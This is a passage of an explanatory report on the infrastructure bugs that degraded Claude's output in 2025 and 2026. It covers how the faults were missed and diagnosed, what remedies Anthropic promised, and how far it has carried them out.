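**Missing tokens.** To choose the next token, the software first narrows the list to the most probable candidates. Anthropic used a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. A bug in the compiler for TPU chips sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug until engineers removed the workaround in August, thinking they had fixed its cause. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected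 some requests for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic switched to the exact method, which was slightly slower.

The company's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that writes a syntax error, for example, can read the error message and fix the code, so the trial still passes. The routing fault was also too rare at first for the tests to detect. Even if every misdirected trial had failed, the pass rate would have fallen by only 0.8 points. Detecting a drop that small takes about 12,000 tasks, by the earlier formula for running two versions on the same tasks, if 10% of results differ between them.

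Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic's controls limit when engineers can look at conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback (report quoted in Willison, 2025), so engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. They also had no good way to connect online complaints with recent changes. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately linked them to that day's change in load balancing.

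Public information also lagged. On September 9, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described the routing fault as affecting a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The 16% figure came out eight days later. In the log, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs.

### Remedies after the 2025 faults

Anthropic promised tests that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous quality tests on the servers customers use, and better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising privacy. It also added an automatic check before each release for unexpected characters.

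The software engineer Mike Hearn thought the plan relied too much on quality tests of this kind. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), he points out that Anthropic seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small part of a program. Anthropic's published example of the compiler bug only prints results for a person to read. A unit test could compare the approximate method with the exact one on thousands of inputs and fail whenever the most likely token was missing. This would take much less effort than detecting the bug from a small change in a coding score, though the test might need many runs because the bug was erratic.

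In 2026, Anthropic immediately confirmed that its API and the systems that run the models were working. The new server tests may have helped, although the company doesn't say so. The tests could not have revealed the spring faults, which were in Claude Code itself.

### Remedies after the 2026 faults

Anthropic made these promises in April 2026:

- More of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code.
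- A broad set of tests would run on each model for every change to the system prompt, along with further ablations.
- Engineers would get new tools for reviewing prompt changes, and instructions to apply changes meant for one model only to that model.
- Any change that might make the agent less intelligent would go through a wider set of tests, a soak period (a trial period before full release) and a gradual rollout.
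- The automated code reviewer would be able to consult additional codebases.

It also reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions.

The wider prompt tests would probably have caught the length limits, since the same kind of test caught them within days. Public builds would have helped less with the deletion bug, because the display experiment hid it in most sessions of those builds too. A gradual rollout might have exposed the lower effort setting sooner if Anthropic had compared users who do difficult work separately from everyone else.

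By mid-2026, Anthropic had carried out some of these changes. Wu told Willison that models have separate system prompts, which keeps a line written for one model from affecting another. Anthropic also runs all the tests for every new model, which is close to, but not the same as, its promise to test every prompt change. Staff still received new features before customers did, so at least some staff were not using the public build.

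Code review has also changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported in October that Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and that one proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The team says that nobody has a complete mental picture of the codebase, and that it still lacks one of the controls it discusses. The deletion bug came from an interaction between Claude Code's handling of long conversations, the API and the model's reasoning, so a reviewer who knew only one of these could easily have missed it. The promise to give the reviewer access to other codebases is therefore one of the more important ones.

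The promised soak periods have not visibly slowed releases. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists about 130 versions between April 20 and September 18, almost one a day and about the same pace as in the ten days before. But a company can ship a change switched off and turn it on later for a few users at a time, so the changelog doesn't show whether Anthropic used the soak periods.

None of these accounts includes the number of harmful changes the new checks have stopped, or how quickly Anthropic now finds the ones that get through. Those two figures would be the best evidence that the remedies work. A few months without reported faults would be weaker evidence, because a bug that deletes reasoning only after an hour of inactivity can affect users for two weeks before anyone identifies it.
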